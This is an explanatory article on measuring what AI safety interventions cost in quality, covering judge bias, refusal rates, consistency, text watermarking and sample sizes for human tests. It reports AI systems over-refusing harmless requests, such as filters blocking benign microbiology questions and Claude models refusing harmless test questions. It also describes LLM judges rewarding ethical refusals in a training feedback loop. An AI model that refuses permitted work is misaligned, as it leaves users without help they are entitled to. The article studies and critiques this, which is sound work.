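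The judge's bias doesn't cancel here because safety training increases the number of responses it applies to, and more comparisons wouldn't correct it.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by counting refusals of harmless requests separately and using the judge only where both models answered. Reporting only the judge's results would be misleading, because they leave out every request that the new model refused. The method for counting refusals also has to detect them reliably.

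The bias could do more harm if developers use LLM judges in training as well as testing. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which judges reward ethical refusals, models learn to produce more of them, and the same kind of judge then gives those refusals high scores.

### Refusals in deployed systems

A developer with a deployed chatbot can measure how much a new safeguard raises the refusal rate on real traffic. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters from 2025 that screen user messages and model responses. This method avoids unrepresentative test questions and compares the same model with and without the safeguard.

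Some of the extra refusals will be correct. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and a filter that blocks all of them raises the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, a third of the extra refusals are of harmful requests. People still have to read a sample of the blocked conversations to find out how many were harmless.

A small increase in the overall refusal rate can also hide a large loss for a few users. Suppose 1% of conversations are about microbiology, and a filter blocks a fifth of those and nothing else. The refusal rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the chatbot becomes nearly useless for some microbiologists. Many of them may stop asking such questions, which would make the refusal rate fall again.

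Outside researchers usually can't see real traffic, so they send test requests through an API, the interface for software developers. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared the APIs of major commercial models with the same companies' web chat interfaces and found the web interfaces consistently more restrictive. They checked this with human experts, two LLM judges and a specialized classifier. API tests may therefore understate how often ordinary users are refused.

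### Consistency across repeated tries

Average accuracy can hide unreliability, just as an average refusal rate hides a loss for microbiologists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The study did not test safety methods, but its way of measuring reliability would be suitable for evaluating them.

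Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right about 97% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six tries to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The estimate averaged 86% for the same five models.

If a model's errors were spread evenly and at random, 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. The questions were selected because at least one earlier model had failed them, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

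Small differences in accuracy can become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. A safety intervention that caused random failures on 0.5% of tries would lower single-try accuracy by about half a point, which most benchmarks couldn't distinguish from noise. But about 8% of 16-try runs would contain at least one of these failures (1 − 0.995¹⁶). This matters for a company that uses a model for a long series of steps, where one failure can ruin the result.

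Refusals contributed to the inconsistency. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, although all the questions were harmless, and this lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 refused on 0.6% of tries, which lowered its score by 2.5 points. The study counted a response as a refusal only if the provider's safety system blocked it, and only Anthropic's models had such refusals. It would have counted a polite refusal in ordinary text as a wrong answer.

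These figures can't show how much the safeguards reduce capability overall, because nobody ran the same models without them. A developer with access to both versions could ask each question several times and compare the share of questions that each version answers correctly every time.

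## Watermarked text: how large a human test must be to rule out a cost

Google has run its Gemini chatbot on live traffic with and without a *text watermark* and compared the feedback from users. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets the company check later whether its model wrote a text, which can help limit misuse such as plagiarism and misinformation. Because a watermark affects nearly everything a model writes, even a small loss of quality would reach many users.

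Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would carry a version of Google's watermark. Many users objected, often because they expected the watermark to make generated code worse.

### How the watermark works

A model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which changes only how the model makes this random choice. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates using its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks randomly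 if they tie. The full version is a knockout tournament with about 30 rounds, each with its own scores. Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores for a text, and an unusually high average suggests that the model wrote it.

Suppose the next word will be "overcast" with a probability of 0.6 or "grey" with a probability of 0.4. Two draws are both "overcast" 36% of the time, both "grey" 16% of the time, and different 48% of the time. The scores matter only when the draws differ:

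| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Probability of writing "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average probability of "overcast" is 0.60, the same as without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting *non-distortionary*. If the model drew three candidates at a time, the average would be 0.588, a slight shift toward the rarer word. Drawing more candidates makes the watermark easier to detect but changes what the model tends to write.

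The method extends the guarantee to a whole response by leaving a token unwatermarked if the sequence of four tokens before it has already appeared earlier in that response. The guarantee doesn't extend to several responses taken together. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, which is a drawback for someone who asks a question several times to get different ideas. Raters who see one answer at a time can't notice this similarity.

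### What the Gemini test can show

Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Dathathri and colleagues concluded that any difference in quality was negligible.

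The test covered real requests of many kinds, and random assignment made the two groups comparable, so it would probably have revealed a watermark that often spoiled answers. But its precision depends on the number of ratings, not the number of responses, because the rates are shares of the feedback received. The article doesn't report how many ratings there were. If 80% of them were thumbs-up, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±1.1 percentage points with one rating per thousand responses, and about ±0.35 points with one per hundred.

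Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a crude measure of quality. Each user saw only one version of an answer, so a slightly duller version would probably have got the same rating. A user who believed a wrong date might have given the answer a thumbs-up. Google could have tested how sensitive the ratings are by including a third model known to be slightly worse. If that model's thumbs-up rate had also been almost the same, the ratings would be very weak evidence that the watermark doesn't reduce quality.

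A smaller study was better suited to finding subtle differences. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Google's Gemma 7B model side by side for 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Anthropic cites both studies in support of its own watermark. It also says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. The mathematical guarantee is probably the best reason to expect little or no loss in single answers. Tests with people are still useful because a company could implement the method incorrectly or choose a setting the guarantee doesn't cover.

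### Tests by other researchers

An early study, *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2023), seemed to find that watermarking greatly reduces text quality. It used GPT-3.5 to compare texts written by a Llama 2 model with and without a watermark. The first watermark tested favors a secret set of tokens, which distorts the model's choices. GPT-3.5 chose the unwatermarked text 67.4% of the time and the watermarked text 25.5% of the time. The second watermark was designed not to distort the model's choices, yet the results were almost identical, at 67.5% and 25.3%.

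Bias in the judge can't fully explain the second result, because a small classifier also learned to distinguish the two kinds of text with more than 80% accuracy. One possible explanation is that Singh and Zou used a single key throughout. The guarantee holds only on average over keys, so any one key may favor certain wordings. Their evidence on quality comes from LLM judges, so we don't know whether human readers would have noticed a loss.

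Other studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Signature vs. Substance* (2025) lists several that found negligible loss using perplexity and contrasts them with Singh and Zou's results. In *Look It Up* (2026), an LLM judge slightly preferred watermarked text, but it was judging how believable each text was as a genuine human review or social media post. It sometimes preferred a text for its more conversational tone, which is little evidence of whether the text was accurate or well argued.

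Human tests by other researchers can be very small. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) showed 12 people ten texts from each of two models. One model's watermarked texts scored 0.12 to 0.28 points lower than unwatermarked text, depending on the quality rated, while the other's scored about the same or better. With ten texts per model, either result could easily be due to which texts the researchers happened to include.

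Human tests are worth the trouble. *SynthID-Image* (2025) found that two image watermarks did well on computed quality metrics but poorly with human raters, who noticed flaws the metrics had missed, especially small ones.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports the most careful independent test of SynthID-Text. Outsiders can't switch off the watermark in Claude or Gemini, so the researchers applied Google's public code, in its non-distortionary setting, to two open models. Each model answered 500 questions and wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. The researchers decided in advance how large a change they would still count as equivalent. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

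| Measure | Counts as equivalent | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of prose | Within 5% | −0.3% (−2.2 to 1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to 2.3) |
| LLM judge's win rate, prose | 45% to 55% | 50.1% (48.4 to 51.8) | 51.5% (49.0 to 54.0) |
| Correct programs | Within 5 points | +0.4 (−1.4 to 2.1) | −3.1 (to just beyond −5) |

They also generated a second set of unwatermarked answers with different random numbers. On prose, the watermark changed the scores no more than changing the random numbers did.

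The judge called most pairs a tie, though, so we don't know whether it would have noticed a slightly worse model. The same is true of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the Gemini test.

Nemecek and colleagues say that watermarking lowers accuracy on code by at most three points, but the interval for Llama extends past five, so a larger loss is possible. It is also puzzling that a non-distortionary watermark lowered accuracy at all. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether the loss comes from the method or from the particular key used.

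### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose people prefer unwatermarked text to watermarked text 55% of the time. A study with 100 comparisons, using the usual 5% significance level, would find no significant difference more than 80% of the time. Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real loss of quality, so a developer who wants to report no loss has an incentive to recruit few raters.

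A *non-inferiority test* removes this advantage. Researchers first choose a margin Δ, the smallest loss they would consider unacceptable. They then assume the loss is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A small study usually can't provide that evidence, so the researchers can't claim that the intervention is harmless.

The number of comparisons needed is fairly easy to work out. Suppose raters choose between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, without ties, and there is truly no loss, so each wins half the time. With *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is $0.5/\sqrt n$. To limit the chance of approving a watermark with a loss of Δ to 5%, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above 0.5 − Δ. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no loss, that threshold has to be 0.842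 standard errors below 0.5. Both conditions hold when

$$\Delta=(1.645+0.842)\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\left(\frac{2.487}{2\Delta}\right)^2\approx\frac{1.55}{\Delta^2}.$$

| Loss to rule out (points of win rate) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,500 |
| 2 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 620 |
| 10 | 155 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With 3,900 comparisons, the watermarked text must be preferred at least about 49.3% of the time to rule out a cost of more than 2 points.

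By this formula, Google's side-by-side study was large enough to have a good chance of ruling out a loss of about 2.3 points, if raters made one comparison for each of the 3,000 questions. Its null result is therefore much more informative than most, although the researchers tested for a difference and did not set a margin.

The table understates the number of comparisons needed if the watermark causes a small but acceptable loss. For example, if the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the gap between them is only 1 point, so the test needs about 15,500 comparisons instead of 3,900.

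Ties reduce the number of comparisons needed but change what the margin means. If half the comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, the variance halves and about 1,950 comparisons are enough for a 2-point margin. But a 2-point loss over all comparisons is then a 4-point loss among those where the rater had a preference. Researchers need to decide in advance which loss they want to rule out.

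Having many people judge the same few answers is not a shortcut. If *m* people judge each pair of answers and their verdicts on a pair have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judgments are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 39 people judging 100 pairs make 3,900 judgments, but with a correlation of just 0.1 these are worth about 810.

The formula doesn't determine what margin to use. The 5-point bound for code in Nemecek and colleagues' study would let a model fall from solving 62% of problems to almost 57%, which many programmers would not accept. Researchers also have to fix the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose one that the watermark passes. A test on prose doesn't rule out a loss on code, so each important use needs its own sample.

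### Combining a few human ratings with many metric scores

Collecting 3,900 human comparisons for every version of an intervention would be expensive. Metric scores are cheap but can be biased. *Prediction-powered evaluation* averages the metric over many outputs, then corrects that average using the gap between human and metric scores on a smaller set.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. The same approach works for a model before and after an intervention. For each prompt *j*, let $d_j$ be the human score of the altered model's answer minus that of the original model's answer, and let $f_j$ be the same difference in metric scores. People rate both answers for *L* prompts, and the metric also scores both answers for another *U* prompts. The estimated change in quality is

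$$\hat\delta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U}f_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(d_j-\lambda f_j\right),$$

where λ sets how much weight the metric gets. With λ = 1, the first term is the metric's estimate of the change and the second is the correction. With λ = 0, only the human ratings count.

The prompts in both groups come from the same source, so the metric terms cancel on average, however biased the metric is. For any fixed λ, the result is therefore an unbiased estimate of what human raters would say. Any bias that the raters share would remain.

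In an earlier example, a safety intervention lowered the true quality of a model's answers by 6 points, but an LLM judge's scores fell by only 2 because its bias had risen by 4. Suppose a developer uses the judge to score 10,000 pairs of answers, and its scores fall by the same 2 points on average. On another 400 pairs, human scores fall by an average of 5.5 points and the judge's by 1.5, so the correction is −4. The combined estimate is −2 − 4 = −6, which is the true change.

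The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta)=\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(f)}{U}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d-\lambda f)}{L}.$$

The first term is small when metric scores are plentiful. The second is small when the metric's differences follow the human ones closely. The best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

and if *U* is much larger than *L*, the variance at that weight is approximately

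$$(1-r^2)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{L},$$

where *r* is the correlation between the human and metric differences. Human ratings alone would give Var(*d*)/*L*, so the method cuts the number of ratings needed by the factor 1 − *r*².

In the example, suppose the human differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's differences 10, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weight is then very close to 1. Human ratings of 400 pairs alone would give a standard error of 1.00, and adding the judge's scores lowers it to about 0.87. Human ratings alone would need about 530 pairs to reach the same precision. With unlimited judge scores, the number of human-rated pairs needed would fall by exactly a quarter.

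A correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce the number of human ratings needed from 3,900 to about 2,900, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 3,500. A useless metric does little harm, because its best weight is near 0. But giving it a weight of 1 could make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone.

### How many ratings translation metrics save

Gao and colleagues ranked metrics by the share of human ratings they would save, which they calculated by averaging *r*² over all pairs of translation systems in a WMT contest. These are the best metric and BLEU for five language pairs:

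| Contest | Languages | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Even the largest of these savings would only reduce the number of ratings needed from 3,900 to about 3,200. The saving depends on how well a metric tracks differences between individual outputs, and metrics' agreement with people on those differences was also weak at WMT25. A metric can therefore rank systems well and still save almost no ratings. For Japanese to English, BLEU's system-level correlation with human scores was 0.94, but using it would have saved less than 2% of the ratings.

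The more valuable benefit is accurate confidence intervals. When Gao and colleagues used only the scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% intervals contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. Correcting the scores with human ratings raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The standard version of the method is unreliable with small samples, though. With 20 rated inputs, it wrongly found one system better in 7 to 12% of simulations in which the two were equal, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to show what chance alone would produce, had an error rate close to 5%. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

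Rating both systems on the same inputs also helps. Using different inputs for each increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

These figures all come from comparing separate translation systems. An altered model may differ much less from its original, and it isn't clear whether a metric would track those smaller differences better or worse. A developer can estimate the correlation from a first batch of ratings before deciding how many more to collect.

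### Which answers people have to rate

The correction works only if people rate answers from both the original model and the altered one, because ratings of the original contain no information about how the intervention changed the judge's bias. In the example, measuring the bias once, on the original model, and subtracting it from every later score would take the same 5 points off both scores and leave the measured loss at 2 points instead of 6.

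The rated prompts must also be a random sample of the prompts that the metric scores. If people rate only short answers because they are quicker to read, the correction will miss any bias in long ones.

A developer who tests several versions of an intervention can reuse the original model's ratings, as long as the prompts and rating instructions stay the same. Each new version needs its own human ratings, even if the only change is a stronger setting.
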